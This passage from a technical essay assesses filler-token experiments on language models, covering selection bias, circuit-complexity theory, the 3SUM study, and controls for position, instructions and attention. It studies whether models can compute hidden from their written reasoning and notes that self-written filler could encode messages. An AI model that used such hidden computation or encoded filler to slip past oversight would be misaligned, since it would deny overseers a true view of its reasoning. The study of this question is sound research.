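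Without filler, Opus 4.5 scored 45.8%, so the gain in the first row appears to be 21.6 points. With prefill the gain is 11.2 points, about half as much. Selection could easily explain the difference. For the model's immediate accuracy with filler to be 57% over all 1,000 problems, it would need to be about 50% on the discarded problems, compared with 67% on the rest, which is a much smaller gap in difficulty than in the invented example. With twice as many examples the gain is 12.5 points, but some of it may come from the extra examples, since the baseline had only ten.

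Opus 4.6 has the largest gain in the paper's comparison of models, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic (90.7% in the appendix). But its interface doesn't allow prefill, and the model wrote out its reasoning in 90% of outputs with filler. With those discarded, the score covers fewer than 100 of the 1,000 problems, probably among the easiest. Counting the discarded problems would put the score anywhere from about 9%, if all were wrong, to about 99%, if all were right. The baseline has a selection problem too, since its margin of 2.4 points fits only about 400 answers. Baherwani and colleagues mark the result as possibly affected by selection, and their abstract gives the largest improvement as 13 points, not 30.

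When the researchers doubled the examples, Opus 4.6 reasoned aloud less often and its accuracy fell by 10 points, as one would expect if selection had inflated the first score. The 80.8% comes from about 320 problems, not far below the baseline's roughly 400, so the remaining 19-point gap may include a real gain. Testing this would require comparing the two conditions on the problems kept in both.

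The same model's gain on multiplication, from 65.7% to 72.8%, is easier to trust. The margins of error for both scores are consistent with about 1,000 answers each, so the researchers cannot have discarded many outputs, and discarding them probably explains little of the 7-point gain. GPT-5.2's 3-point gain on arithmetic is more doubtful, because the margins of error are consistent with about 1,000 answers without filler but only a little over 500 with it.

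### Filler written by the model

In most of these tests, the experimenter supplies the filler. Letting the model write it is closer to how a model might use filler in practice, but the model may then reason aloud, skip the filler or write the wrong amount. It could also encode a message by varying the filler from question to question, which it can't do when the filler is fixed.

Opus 4.5 scored slightly higher when it repeated the word "pause" itself than when Baherwani and colleagues prefilled it. The scores were 82.0% and 80.7% on multiplication, and 53.5% and 52.5% on arithmetic. They call self-written filler the most effective set-up, but its advantage of about one point is within the noise. The margins of error are consistent with about 1,000 answers per score, so this model seems to have reasoned aloud far less when writing "pause" than when counting to 100.

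Training a model to write its own filler didn't produce a lasting gain. Baherwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-235B with reinforcement learning, then tested it on 10,000 multiplication problems. It scored 73.3% when it wrote random numbers as filler, 73.6% when the random numbers were prefilled, and 73.2% with no filler.

Kimi K2.5 rarely reasoned in words but often got the filler wrong. Brauer and colleagues gave the model solved examples with filler and told it not to explain its work or reason in words. Of 1,300 attempts at systems of equations, 927 (71%) followed the format. In another 21% the model skipped the dots and answered immediately, in 7% it wrote the wrong number of dots, and in 1% it reasoned in words. Among the attempts that followed the format, accuracy was 28.7% without filler, 39.2% with 25 dots and 45.8% with 25 counting tokens.

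Written reasoning can't explain these gains, because there was hardly any and the researchers removed it. Selection could still explain them if the model skipped the filler more often on hard questions, though the figures would understate the gain if it did so more often on easy ones. The paper gives only one overall compliance rate. If that rate applies to each kind of filler and every rejected attempt counts as wrong, counting tokens would score about 33%, still above the baseline, and dots about 28%, just below it. Counting every rejected attempt as wrong is harsh, since some of those answers must have been right. Kimi K2.5 also improved from 31% to 46% on the same task when the researchers prefilled the filler, so selection probably explains little of the gain with self-written counting.

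When the model skips the filler and answers immediately, the experimenter can score the answer normally instead of marking it wrong or discarding it. The experimenter can then compare all the questions for which the prompt asked for filler with the same questions without it. This understates the effect of filler that the model actually writes, but it keeps skipping from biasing which questions are compared.

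### Models that don't allow prefill

Companies increasingly restrict these methods in their commercial models. Anthropic rejects any request to Claude Fable 5.2 that prefills the reply or turns thinking off, and the model determines when and how much to think. Researchers can also get a bare answer by forcing a model to call a tool, such as a program that accepts only a number. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, that model doesn't allow forced tool calls either, though it still supports structured outputs, which fix the form of the reply.

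Filler tests don't always need prefill, because any model accepts filler in the user's message, where Brauer and colleagues usually put it. If the interface allows it, the experimenter can turn thinking off, ask for structured output, and check whether any reasoning remains. More examples may also help, as they did for Opus 4.5, but the baseline should get the same number.

If thinking is always on, requiring a structured output doesn't prevent reasoning before the answer, because the model can work out the answer in its thinking block and then fill in the form. The experimenter can choose the lowest effort setting, sample each question several times and keep only answers for which the model did no thinking, provided the interface shows whether it did any. Comparing the two conditions on questions that have such answers in both can still reveal a gain, but only for questions the model sometimes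 answers without thinking. If there are too few of these questions, the test can't measure the gain for immediate answers, even if overall accuracy rises a lot.

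## Choosing problems that extra positions could help solve

Even a test that prevents visible reasoning can miss hidden computation if it uses the wrong problems. Extra positions can't help with a problem that the model already solves without them, or with one that needs more sequential steps than the model's layers can perform. Suitable problems require more work than the few positions at the end of the question can do, but the model can split that work into parts and do them in parallel.

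### Total work and the longest chain

When the filler is in the prompt, the model processes the question, the filler and the answer label in a single forward pass. The filler adds positions to that pass but no layers. People sometimes describe these problems as needing more than one forward pass, but that is misleading.

A toy model makes the distinction exact. Suppose each position can do one step of a calculation per layer and can use any result from the layers below. A problem has $W$ steps in total, and its longest chain, in which each step needs the result of the one before, has $c$ steps. By a standard result on parallel scheduling, the number of layers $T$ that $p$ positions need satisfies

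$$\max\left(c, \frac{W}{p}\right) \le T \le c + \frac{W-c}{p}.$$

More positions reduce the terms that contain $p$, but $T$ cannot fall below $c$. For example, if a model with 10 layers has two positions in which to work after the question, adding ten dots gives it twelve.

| Problem | Steps | Longest chain | Layers needed with 2 positions | Layers needed with 12 positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
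| Small | 12 | 4 | 6–8 | 4 |
| Wide | 40 | 4 | 20–22 | 4–7 |
| Long | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The model solves the small problem either way. It can solve the wide one only with the dots. The long one needs written steps.

Positions in a real transformer do far more than one operation per layer, and each can read only from itself and earlier positions. This limit on reading makes filler more useful than the toy model implies. London and Kanade (2025) point out in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* that only the last token of the input can read all of it. Every filler token after the question can also read the whole question.

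Researchers also have to measure the longest chain after rearranging the steps to make that chain as short as possible. Combining 256 permutations one after another takes 255 steps, but a model could combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and finish in 8 rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define depth by the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. Their example of a problem that probably has no shallow circuit is planning in a Markov decision process, which means choosing a series of actions whose results are partly random.

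### TC⁰ and quantifier depth

Without written steps, a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰. A problem is in TC⁰ if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it for every input length $n$, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of $n$. These circuits use simple gates, including threshold gates, which output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1.

Parity, the question of whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones, shows what such circuits can do. It looks like a long chain, since one could read the string from left to right and flip a switch at every 1. A threshold circuit needs only two layers. In the first, gate $j$ outputs $t_j = 1$ if the string contains at least $j$ ones. For 10110, which has three, the outputs are 1, 1, 1, 0, 0. The second layer computes

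$$t_1 - t_2 + t_3 - t_4 + t_5 = 1 - 1 + 1 - 0 + 0 = 1,$$

and this alternating sum is always 1 for an odd number of ones and 0 for an even number.

A transformer also has a fixed number of layers, and threshold circuits of fixed depth can imitate each of them. For a text of $m$ tokens, the whole circuit needs at most about $m^a$ gates for some constant $a$. With $n^b$ filler tokens after a question of $n$ tokens, the text has at most $2n^b$ tokens, so the circuit needs at most about

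$$(2n^b)^a = 2^a n^{ab}$$

gates. That is still a power of $n$, and the depth is the same as before. This is why, as Pfau and colleagues argue, polynomially many filler tokens leave a transformer within TC⁰.

In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) prove that filler lets a transformer solve everything in TC⁰, which earlier work had left open. Their proof applies to a slightly idealised transformer whose attention goes only to the best-matching positions. It uses logical formulas with quantifiers, which are phrases such as "there is a number" or "for every number". Quantifier depth is the number of quantifiers nested inside one another. "Some number in the list is 7" has depth one, "some two numbers in the list add up to 10" has depth two, and "some three numbers in the list add up to 10" has depth three.

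Attention naturally handles pairs, because it compares each position with every other. For formulas with more variables, Merrill and Sabharwal assign each filler token one combination of values. With $k$ variables that range over $n$ positions, this takes $n^k$ tokens. Each token checks its own combination, and attention then counts how many pass to determine whether any do, or whether a majority do. The number of layers needed depends on how the formula is nested. To go beyond TC⁰, they add loops that repeat layers more often for longer inputs.

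It's harder to prove that a transformer can't solve some problems without filler. London and Kanade proved this for transformers that store each number with a fixed number of bits. Without filler, these transformers can compute only some of the functions in AC⁰, a smaller class than TC⁰ because its circuits have no threshold gates. With polynomially many filler tokens, they can compute all of AC⁰. If the number of bits grows slowly with the input length, transformers with filler can compute every function in TC⁰. London and Kanade couldn't prove that these transformers need filler to do so, because too little was known about the limits of TC⁰ circuits.

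London and Kanade therefore tested parity by experiment, using a two-layer transformer and strings of 20 to 300 bits. Without filler, accuracy fell to chance by 100 bits. When every position could read the whole string, accuracy stayed nearly perfect up to 200 bits, and filler did better still. No version learned the task from right and wrong answers alone. The filler model was also trained to produce the threshold values $t_j$ at the filler positions, while the ordinary model got the running parity as a hint. Some of the difference in accuracy may therefore come from the different hints.

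These theorems describe what happens as inputs grow, so they can't settle whether a particular model needs filler for a particular test. Every problem of fixed size is in TC⁰, because a circuit could store all the answers. For products of two four-digit numbers, the table would have 81 million entries. Theoretical estimates of capacity can also be far too high. Pfau and colleagues note that, by one such estimate, a transformer with 10 million parameters could search a list of 10,000 inputs for three that sum to zero, but in their experiment a model with more than three times as many parameters failed on lists of 12.

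### The 3SUM experiment

That search problem is called 3SUM. In the version Pfau and colleagues use, each input is a short row of digits, and the model must say whether any three different inputs add up to zero in every digit position. Each position is added separately, and only the last digit of its sum is kept. One example has the inputs A = 01, B = 10, C = 73 and D = 27. The simplest parallel method adds every pair and checks whether the list contains the input that would bring the sum to 00.

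| Pair | Sum | Third input needed | In the list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A + B | 11 | 99 | No |
| A + C | 74 | 36 | No |
| A + D | 28 | 82 | No |
| B + C | 83 | 27 | Yes, D |
| B + D | 37 | 73 | Yes, C |
| C + D | 90 | 10 | Yes, B |

The answer is "True" because B, C and D add up to 00. None of the six rows depends on another, so six dots could each handle one. At each dot, the model would add the two inputs in one layer and look for a third that brings the total to 00 in the next. It would then check at the answer position whether any dot had a match. A list of 12 inputs has 66 pairs and 220 triples, so the amount of work grows quickly with the length of the list, but the number of sequential steps stays small.

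Pfau and colleagues trained small Llama models from scratch, with 34 million parameters, four layers and six attention heads per layer. They used 10 million training problems and 2,000 test problems. In the filler condition, half of the training examples had dots between the problem and the answer, and the rest had a chain of thought that listed the pair sums in a fixed order, as in the table. The test used only dots. The baseline models trained on immediate answers, with five times as many passes through the data.

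With three digits per input, both kinds of model solved lists of six. The gap then widened with length, and at 12 inputs the model scored 100% with filler and 66% without it, which Pfau and colleagues describe as near random. The result on short lists is important because it shows that the baseline models could learn the task and its answer format. They failed only when there was more to compute. (Pfau and colleagues found a smaller gain on a related task, 2SUM-Transform.)

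The filler models also differed from the baseline models in their training, since only the filler models saw written pair sums. In a second comparison, the baseline models trained partly on chains of thought too, and a gap still appeared on lists of eight inputs once each input had six digits.

To check that the model used the dots for computation, Pfau and colleagues took a model trained on lists of 14 items, froze all but its last attention layer, and retrained that layer to answer with fewer dots. Accuracy rose steadily with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of the original number. On problems easy enough to solve without filler, the model reached 100% accuracy with 2% of the dots.

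But the models learned to use dots only from a particular kind of example. When all the training examples had dots and none had written sums, accuracy on lists of 14 stayed at about 71% in all three runs, no better than without filler. Pfau and colleagues also tried chains of thought in which each step depended on the last. These chains added the first digits of three inputs and went on to the next digits only if that sum was zero. In eight of nine runs, models trained on a mixture of these chains and dot examples did no better with dots than the baseline. The ninth scored above 95% on lists of ten, but it reached 93% with a tenth of the dots, so it probably made little use of them.

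A row of dots can't reproduce such a chain, because the model must know the result of one step before choosing the next. Most written reasoning works this way, so Pfau and colleagues doubted that the language models of 2024 would benefit from filler. Large models later did benefit without any filler training, so special training examples aren't always necessary, though nobody has shown how those models acquired the ability.

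### Tasks for existing models

Researchers can't choose what a finished commercial model has learned, so they look for tasks it can nearly do without written reasoning. Brauer and colleagues used four kinds of question, each with an intermediate result they could name and look for inside the model.

| Task | Example | DeepSeek V3 | Kimi K2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-fact addition | The age at which Mozart died plus 93 | 54% → 72% | |
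| 2-fact addition | The atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Two-hop letters | The last letter of the capital of Haryana | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| Systems of equations | A linear function of one of several variables | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

The scores with filler vary in the type and length of filler used, and Kimi K2 was tested on easier equations. The score of Kimi K2.5, a later version trained to reason, rose from 39% to 48% on 2-fact addition with filler.

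The theory alone doesn't explain the sizes of these gains. DeepSeek V3 gained least on the problems that require retrieving two atomic numbers, the most obviously parallel work in the table, and most on the equations, where each step depends on the one before. On the atomic number problems, it usually failed at the addition rather than the retrieval, which may be one reason that extra positions for retrieval helped little. An experimenter therefore needs to consider which step the model fails at, as well as whether the steps can be done in parallel.

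Baherwani and colleagues used two kinds of arithmetic. The first was multiplying two four-digit numbers, which involves 16 products of single digits that the model could compute in parallel, followed by additions and carries. The second was nested arithmetic. A short example is ((1 + 3) − (15 % 7)) × 2, where % gives the remainder after division. The model can work out 1 + 3 = 4 and 15 % 7 = 1 at the same time, but it has to subtract before doubling the result to get 6.

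With numbers from 1 to 100 as filler, DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy rose from 70.6% to 77.9% on multiplication, but its change on nested arithmetic, from 34.5% to 32.7%, was within the noise. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 10 points or more on both. Results on one task therefore can't show whether a model has a general ability to use filler tokens.

Nested arithmetic would also allow a more direct test of the width explanation. Seven operations can form a chain seven steps long or a balanced tree three steps deep. If filler helps by adding parallel capacity, uplift should be larger on the trees, provided the experimenter adjusts the numbers so that accuracy without filler is about the same on both sets. Adding branches without deepening the tree should increase uplift further, until the model runs out of positions.

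### Known facts and new combinations

Filler tokens can't help a model add a number to tungsten's atomic number if it can't recall the atomic number. The model usually gets such questions wrong both with and without filler, so including them makes the measured uplift smaller. For 1-fact addition, Brauer and colleagues first asked the model for each fact on its own and kept only those it got right at least three times in four. This doesn't bias the comparison, because the same facts appear with and without filler. They also excluded from the test any facts used in the solved examples.

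Questions about the letters in a word the model must recall need a check on each part. To give the last letter of Haryana's capital, for example, the model must know that the capital is Chandigarh and that Chandigarh ends in "h". The second part isn't trivial, because a model reads words as tokens and doesn't see their letters directly.

Each sum should be new to the model, even if the fact is familiar. Brauer and colleagues add a random two-digit number to each fact, so the model might have to add 93 to Mozart's age at death, 35, in one question and a different number in another. Their 319 facts and 90 possible addends would give almost 29,000 questions before filtering. The training data are unlikely to contain many of these sums, so the model has to do the addition.

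The equation problems require no factual knowledge. In one example, the prompt sets a variable called *bec* to 50, defines *cad* as 2 × *bec* − 21, and asks for 2 × *cad* − 29. This makes *cad* 79 and the answer 129. The prompt also defines irrelevant variables, so the model has to keep track of which value belongs to which name. Otherwise, it could succeed by applying each operation to the most recent number.

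### Shortcuts in two-hop questions

Questions that combine two facts are especially prone to shortcuts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (Yang, Kassner and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model that reasons through both steps first retrieves the year, 1984, and then the host, the United States. But many documents mention both Johansson and the United States, so a model could connect the two without retrieving the year. It could also guess the United States because it is a common answer.

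Yang and colleagues built a test of 7,232 two-hop questions that removes most of these opportunities. They searched a collection of 4.8 billion documents and kept a question only if the person or place it started from never appeared in the same document as the answer. They counted a model's answer only if the model knew both facts separately. They also asked each question with the key information replaced by a generic phrase, such as "in the year the person was born", and dropped the question as guessable if the model still answered correctly.

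Without these controls, models appeared to combine facts successfully about three times as often on a similar set of questions. In an earlier dataset about celebrities, the starting person and the answer appeared together in at least one document for 85% of questions. Even with the controls, performance depended heavily on the type of unstated link between the facts. GPT-4o succeeded on 84.5% of questions where the link was a country and 5.7% of those where it was a year. These models are from 2024, and newer ones do better, but an average score alone could still reflect the mix of questions more than the model's ability.

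A shortcut that works equally well with and without filler raises both scores and leaves less room for uplift. It is a more serious problem if filler helps the model use the shortcut. Accuracy would then rise, perhaps even through real computation at the filler positions, but the experimenter would be wrong to conclude that the model had combined two facts. Brauer and colleagues' letter questions would benefit from the same check. Many capitals have names ending in "a", so one could ask for the last letter of an unnamed country's capital and see how often the model's guess matches the answer.

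Yang and colleagues drop a question as guessable only when the model answers both the full and reduced versions correctly. If an experimenter applied this rule separately with and without filler, the two conditions could lose different questions, and every lost question would be one the model had answered correctly. It's safer to drop a question from both conditions if the model can guess its answer in either.

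### Headroom

A task can show a gain from filler only if the model gets some problems wrong without it. When Baherwani and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 without filler, it scored 99.8% on nested arithmetic and 98.5% on multiplication, so the largest possible gains were 0.2 and 1.5 percentage points. They excluded a third task, counting the variables in a piece of code, from their comparison because most of the models already got nearly everything right.

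Very hard problems are just as uninformative. Without solved examples, Qwen3.5-397B got no multiplication problems right, and none of the 17 fillers changed that. In the same set of local runs, it scored 0.9% on nested arithmetic with ten solved examples, and filler again had no effect. Baherwani and colleagues conclude that a model needs some ability at a task before filler can help. These results are consistent with that conclusion, but filler could also have caused an improvement too small to produce right answers. Such an improvement would show up in the probability the model assigns to the right answer.

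Good tasks have adjustable difficulty. Baherwani and colleagues chose four-digit multiplication because most models solve more than 90% of three-digit problems without reasoning, while five-digit problems are too hard even for frontier models. Brauer and colleagues made the equations easier for Kimi K2 by using only 2 as a multiplier and limiting the added constants to 30 or less. This gave Kimi K2 room to improve, but its 18-point gain isn't directly comparable with DeepSeek V3's 30-point gain on the harder version.

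A baseline accuracy between roughly 30% and 70% leaves room for filler to raise or lower the score. The experimenter should adjust the difficulty on one set of problems and run the test on another, and must never select questions because the model failed them without filler. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly and filler has no effect. Without filler, the model will fail about 500. If the experimenter keeps only those and asks them again with filler, the model will answer about 250 correctly, and accuracy will appear to rise from 0% to 50%.

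It's also better to test several levels of difficulty than to look for a single ideal one. In the 3SUM experiment, the model needed filler on long lists but not on short ones, as expected if the dots provided extra capacity. A large model should likewise gain little on easy problems, more on harder ones, and little again on problems that are far too hard for it. A gain of the same size at every level, including easy problems with room to improve, would suggest a more general cause, such as a clearer answer format.

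### Scoring two tasks at once

Baherwani and colleagues also tested whether filler helps a model apply a second rule while it multiplies. The system prompt told the model to reply "N/A" instead of the product $x$ whenever $x$ met a certain condition. They tested three conditions separately: $x$ is odd, $x$ leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, and $4x$ leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7.

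On problems that met the easiest condition, Claude Opus 4.5 correctly replied "N/A" 33.5% of the time without filler and 44.5% with it. It multiplied as accurately on the other problems as it did in the ordinary test. Even if the Opus scores cover only the 240 or so of the 1,000 multiplication problems that have an odd product, the 11-point gain is about 2.5 standard errors. On the harder conditions, the changes from 8.7% to 10.0% and from 0.3% to 1.2% weren't significant.

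Qwen3-235B seemed to improve far more, but only on one of its two tasks.

| Condition | Filler | Correct "N/A" replies | Correct products on other problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ is odd | No | 0.0% | 69.4% | 52.5% |
| | Yes | 98.8% | 52.1% | 63.5% |
| Remainder 2 after division by 3 | No | 0.0% | 69.8% | 54.6% |
| | Yes | 39.0% | 44.5% | 43.3% |
| $4x$ has remainder 5 after division by 7 | No | 0.0% | 68.4% | 60.3% |
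| | Yes | 0.0% | 68.1% | 60.0% |

The two tasks need separate scores because a gain on one can hide a loss on the other. With the easiest condition, overall accuracy rose by 11 points even though accuracy on the main task, multiplication, fell by 17. The "N/A" replies were almost perfect, so scoring only those would also have hidden the drop.

The table still doesn't show why Qwen's multiplication got worse. The model may have miscalculated more products, or it may have wrongly replied "N/A" to problems that didn't meet the condition. Counting the false "N/A" replies would distinguish these errors. A model that replied "N/A" to everything would score 100% in the third column and 0% in the fourth.

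The test also measures something simpler than it appears to, because a model can check each condition without computing the product. The product is odd exactly when both factors are odd, which the model can tell from their last digits. It can also check the other conditions from the remainders of the two factors. The third, for example, holds exactly when $x$ leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. The model can therefore do this alongside the multiplication, which makes the check a suitable task for extra positions.

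But a lack of computing capacity doesn't easily explain the low baselines. Without filler, Opus 4.5 gets about 72% of products completely right, including the last digit, yet it flagged only a third of the odd products. Qwen3-235B never replied "N/A" without filler, even though checking two last digits is much easier than the multiplication it mostly got right. Both models probably failed to apply the rule in many cases where they could have done the arithmetic. Qwen also wrote its own filler in these runs, and counting to 100 before answering may have made it more likely to follow the instruction.

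A useful control would keep the "N/A" rule but base it on something the model can read directly, such as whether the first factor begins with a 7. If filler raised scores just as much on this control, the gain would come mainly from the model following the instruction more reliably. If filler helped only when the rule required a calculation, extra computation would be a better explanation.

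## Controlling for position, prompt length and formatting

Filler tokens change a prompt in several ways besides giving the model more positions at which to compute. The prompt gets longer, the answer comes at a later position, and the question is further from the answer. The solved examples look different, the instructions may mention the filler, and attention spreads over more tokens. Any of these changes could raise accuracy even if the model does no work on the question at the filler positions.

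Filler can make a prompt much longer. Baherwani and colleagues gave 13 models the numbers from 1 to 100 as filler. The sequence takes up about 200 tokens, and repeating it in ten solved examples and the test question added about 2,200 tokens to the prompt, 2,000 of them in the examples.

Length alone doesn't generally help. *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) found that repeating prompts improved accuracy, but padding them with periods to the same length didn't. *Think before you speak* (2023) likewise reports no gain from adding 10 or 50 periods in models with ordinary training. But a model that gains from filler might, unusually, also gain from length, so the experimenter has to run a length control on that model.

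### Filler before the question

The strongest simple control is to move the same filler in front of the question, in both the solved examples and the test problem. The prompt then has the same tokens in a different order, so its length, the position number of the answer, the number of extra tokens competing for attention and the number of layer computations all stay the same.

Unlike filler after the question, filler before it can't attend to the question. If the instructions and examples never change, the states at these filler positions are identical for every test question, so they can't hold an intermediate result such as tungsten's atomic number, 74. At most, they can put the model in a state that helps with every question.

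Baherwani and colleagues ran this control on Claude Opus 4.5, with the word "pause" as filler and 1,000 problems per task.

| Prompt | Multiplication | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| No filler | 71.8% | 45.8% |
| Filler after the question | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| Filler after the question, not mentioned in the instructions | 80.8% | 51.7% |
| Filler before the question | 73.4% | 44.2% |

With filler before the question, both scores stay within noise of the baseline. They are 7.3 and 8.3 points higher with filler after the question than with filler before it. Even if the runs are treated as unpaired, the 95% intervals for these differences are about 4 to 11 and 4 to 13 points. Prompt length and position number therefore can't explain most of the gain.

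The control doesn't rule out a small general effect. For multiplication, the 95% interval for the effect of putting filler before the question runs from about −2 to +5.5 points. Brauer and colleagues give no figures for their matching null result, so it's unclear how small an effect they could have detected.

Baherwani and colleagues normally put filler in the model's reply, so moving it before the question also moves it to the user's side of the conversation. The move therefore changes both the formatting and whether the filler tokens can attend to the question. Brauer and colleagues avoid this problem when they keep the filler in the user's message.

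Whether filler appears in the user's message or the model's output may not matter much. In *Score × Decoder*, Cheng, Lin and Yang (2026) had the small model Qwen3-1.7B judge solutions to maths problems, with filler in its reasoning block, its reply or the user's message. All three placements made the model slightly better at ranking a correct solution first, but none was consistently best and none improved the ranking as a whole. This result comes from only one small model on a different kind of task, so a filler test should still keep the placement the same where possible.

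### The distance from question to answer

Moving filler from before the question to after it puts more distance between the question and the answer. It also adds positions that can attend to the question. Ordinary prompts can't separate the effects of these two changes, because any text between the question and the answer, even an unrelated paragraph about the weather, causes both.

With an open-weights model, the experimenter can change the distance between the question and the answer without adding text. Most of these models use rotary position encoding, in which the attention score between two tokens depends on their contents and on how far apart they are. If the question ends at position 40, the experimenter can start "Answer:" at position 141 instead of 41. Attention then treats the question as 100 tokens further away, although the model has no extra tokens for computation. If accuracy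 rises as much as it does with 100 dots, the added distance probably explains the gain from the dots.

The solved examples need the same gaps in the numbering as the test question, or the question will look different from them. Even then, the model was probably never trained with such gaps, so a drop in accuracy could be due to the unfamiliar input. The control also adds no tokens to attend to, so it tests only the effect of distance and would miss a gain that needs both distance and extra tokens.

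Rotary encoding also makes the answer's position number less of a concern. Adding 100 to every position number in the prompt leaves the distances between tokens unchanged, so the model should behave the same. The number itself could matter in older models such as GPT-2, which learned a separate vector for each position.

*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) gives evidence that a text's place in the prompt can matter a great deal. In its experiment, a conflicting wrong answer was inserted into each of 500 worked solutions to school maths problems. The model followed the wrong answer 5% of the time when it came at the start, 1% in the middle and 39% at the end, which shows that position matters. The paper instead attributes the effect at the end to the text's content, because a neutral sentence in the same place led to that wrong answer in none of 100 cases. That result shows only that the content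 is necessary, since the neutral sentence gave the model no wrong answer to follow.

If text near the end of the prompt has more influence, filler that pushes the question back should usually hurt accuracy. It could help on problems with distracting numbers, such as the irrelevant variables in Brauer and colleagues' equations, if the model tends to use the last number it read. In one of Baherwani and colleagues' settings, filler helped even when the researchers blocked it from attending to the question, so distance or attention can sometimes produce a gain. Outside researchers can't renumber positions or block attention in commercial models such as Opus 4.5, and the role of distance in those models remains unknown.

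### Instructions and solved examples

The instructions are the easiest thing to control. As the table shows, removing the hint about filler made no clear difference to Opus 4.5's accuracy on either task. Baherwani and colleagues didn't mention filler in the instructions for their comparison of 13 models, so Opus 4.5's gains of 10 and 11 points there didn't depend on a hint either.

Brauer and colleagues announce the filler and put the label "Filler:" in front of it. Running their prompts without the announcement and the label would show whether either contributes. The solved examples would still demonstrate the format.

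The examples could matter more than the instructions. In Brauer and colleagues' tests, roughly 70–90% of the attention from the answer position went to the instructions and examples, with or without filler. Both groups' main comparisons change the examples and the test question together, so separating their effects requires testing all four combinations. Suppose the accuracies are as follows.

| | Test question without filler | Test question with filler |
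|---|---|---|
| Examples without filler | 50% | 54% |
| Examples with filler | 47% | 58% |

The usual comparison gives an uplift of 8 points, from 50% to 58%. Adding filler to the test question raises accuracy by 4 points when the examples have none and by 11 when they do. Both figures are biased, because in two of the four cells the test question breaks the pattern that the examples set. If breaking the pattern lowers accuracy, 4 is too low and 11 is too high. Let $a_{et}$ be the accuracy, where $e$ and $t$ are 1 if the examples and the test question have filler and 0 if they don't. The average of the two differences is

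$$\frac{(a_{01}-a_{00})+(a_{11}-a_{10})}{2} = \frac{4+11}{2} = 7.5 \text{ points}.$$

If breaking the pattern lowers the score equally in both directions, the two reductions cancel out, and the filler after the test question accounts for 7.5 of the 8 points. We can't tell from this calculation whether the reductions are equal or why filler after the test question helps.

Leaving out the examples removes the mismatch, but the model sees filler for the first time in the test question. At one filler count and with no examples, Baherwani and colleagues' 17 fillers lowered Qwen3-235B's accuracy on multiplication by 1.8 points on average. With one example, they raised it by 2.1 points on average, and 16 of the 17 helped. One solved problem can't teach a model much about multiplication, so the example may mainly have shown the model what to do after the filler. However, all 17 fillers share a baseline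 in each setting, so an error in that baseline would shift all 17 results together. If each baseline was a single run of 1,000 problems, the swing of 3.9 points is only about 1.7 standard errors.

### Attention and the activation-shift explanation

Any attention weight on the filler has to come from other tokens. Suppose the filler receives a total share $w$ of one position's attention, and the relative weights of the other tokens don't change. If $o$ is what attention returned before and $\bar v$ is the weighted average of the filler's value vectors, attention now returns

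$$o' = (1-w)\,o + w\,\bar v.$$

If each of 50 slashes gets 0.2% of the attention, their total weight $w$ is 10%. The attention output is then 90% of the original signal plus 10% of $\bar v$, the slashes' average value vector. Because the slashes are all alike, this added term has nearly the same direction at every position.

Shi and colleagues base their explanation on this change, which they argue spreads out the inputs to the first layer's MLP so that fewer of its activations stay close to zero. Digits, mathematical operators and conjunctions have more near-zero activations than other tokens, and they think strengthening those activations helps the model reason.

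To test the explanation, the researchers left out the slashes and moved some of the near-zero activations away from zero by random amounts. On 500 competition problems, this raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 72.4% to 73.4%, while slashes raised it to 75.0%. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy rose from 43.0% to 45.8% with the changed activations and to 44.9% with slashes. Changing the activations produced less than half of the slashes' gain in Qwen but a larger gain than slashes in Llama. The differences are small, and the results depended on settings the researchers chose for each model, so the explanation is plausible but not well established.

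The researchers put their slashes between the general instructions and the question, where the control in the filler tests also has them. When they tried other positions on one model, only this one helped.

| Place of the slashes | Accuracy on the 500 problems |
|---|---|
| No slashes | 72.4% |
| Start of the instructions | 69.6% |
| Between instructions and question | 75.0% |
| End of the input | 0.0% |
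| Random place | 51.2% |

The model continued the slashes at the end of its input instead of answering, so the zero is not evidence for or against hidden computation. A label such as "Answer:" after the filler normally prevents this. Without one, the experiment has no usable condition with filler after the question.

In Shi and colleagues' experiments, putting slashes before the question raised scores on the 500 problems by at most 2.6 points. The Opus 4.5 test could not detect a gain that small, so its null results don't contradict theirs. A gain of that size is also too small to explain most of Opus 4.5's improvement from filler after the question.

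The explanation also works less well for filler after the test question. That filler comes too late to change how the model processes the question, so it can shift activations only from the filler onwards, for example at "Answer:". Filler in the solved examples comes before the test question and could shift its activations. Putting filler only in the examples, as in the four-way comparison, tests for this.

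Brauer and colleagues' measurements suggest that the dots do more than dilute attention. If the ten dots in DeepSeek V3 had drawn their 13% of the answer position's attention evenly from everything else, the question's share at layer 40 would have fallen from 15.8% to about 13.7%, not to 3–4%. The dots in turn gave 5–12% of their own attention to the question in the middle layers, as one would expect if information passed from the question through the dots to the answer. But some parts of attention may simply favour nearby tokens, and the dots now stand where the question used to, so attention figures alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

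### Gains in small models

Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, found some of the largest gains in the smallest model they tested. They placed between 16 and 8,192 spaces, line breaks, periods or similar characters just before "Answer:" in multiple-choice prompts that contained no solved examples. With 64 spaces, accuracy on ARC (science questions) and MMLU (general knowledge) changed as follows:

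| Model | ARC | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 42.7% → 53.0% | 40.6% → 43.9% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 74.9% → 73.9% | 60.0% → 57.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.6% → 80.3% | 65.0% → 67.0% |
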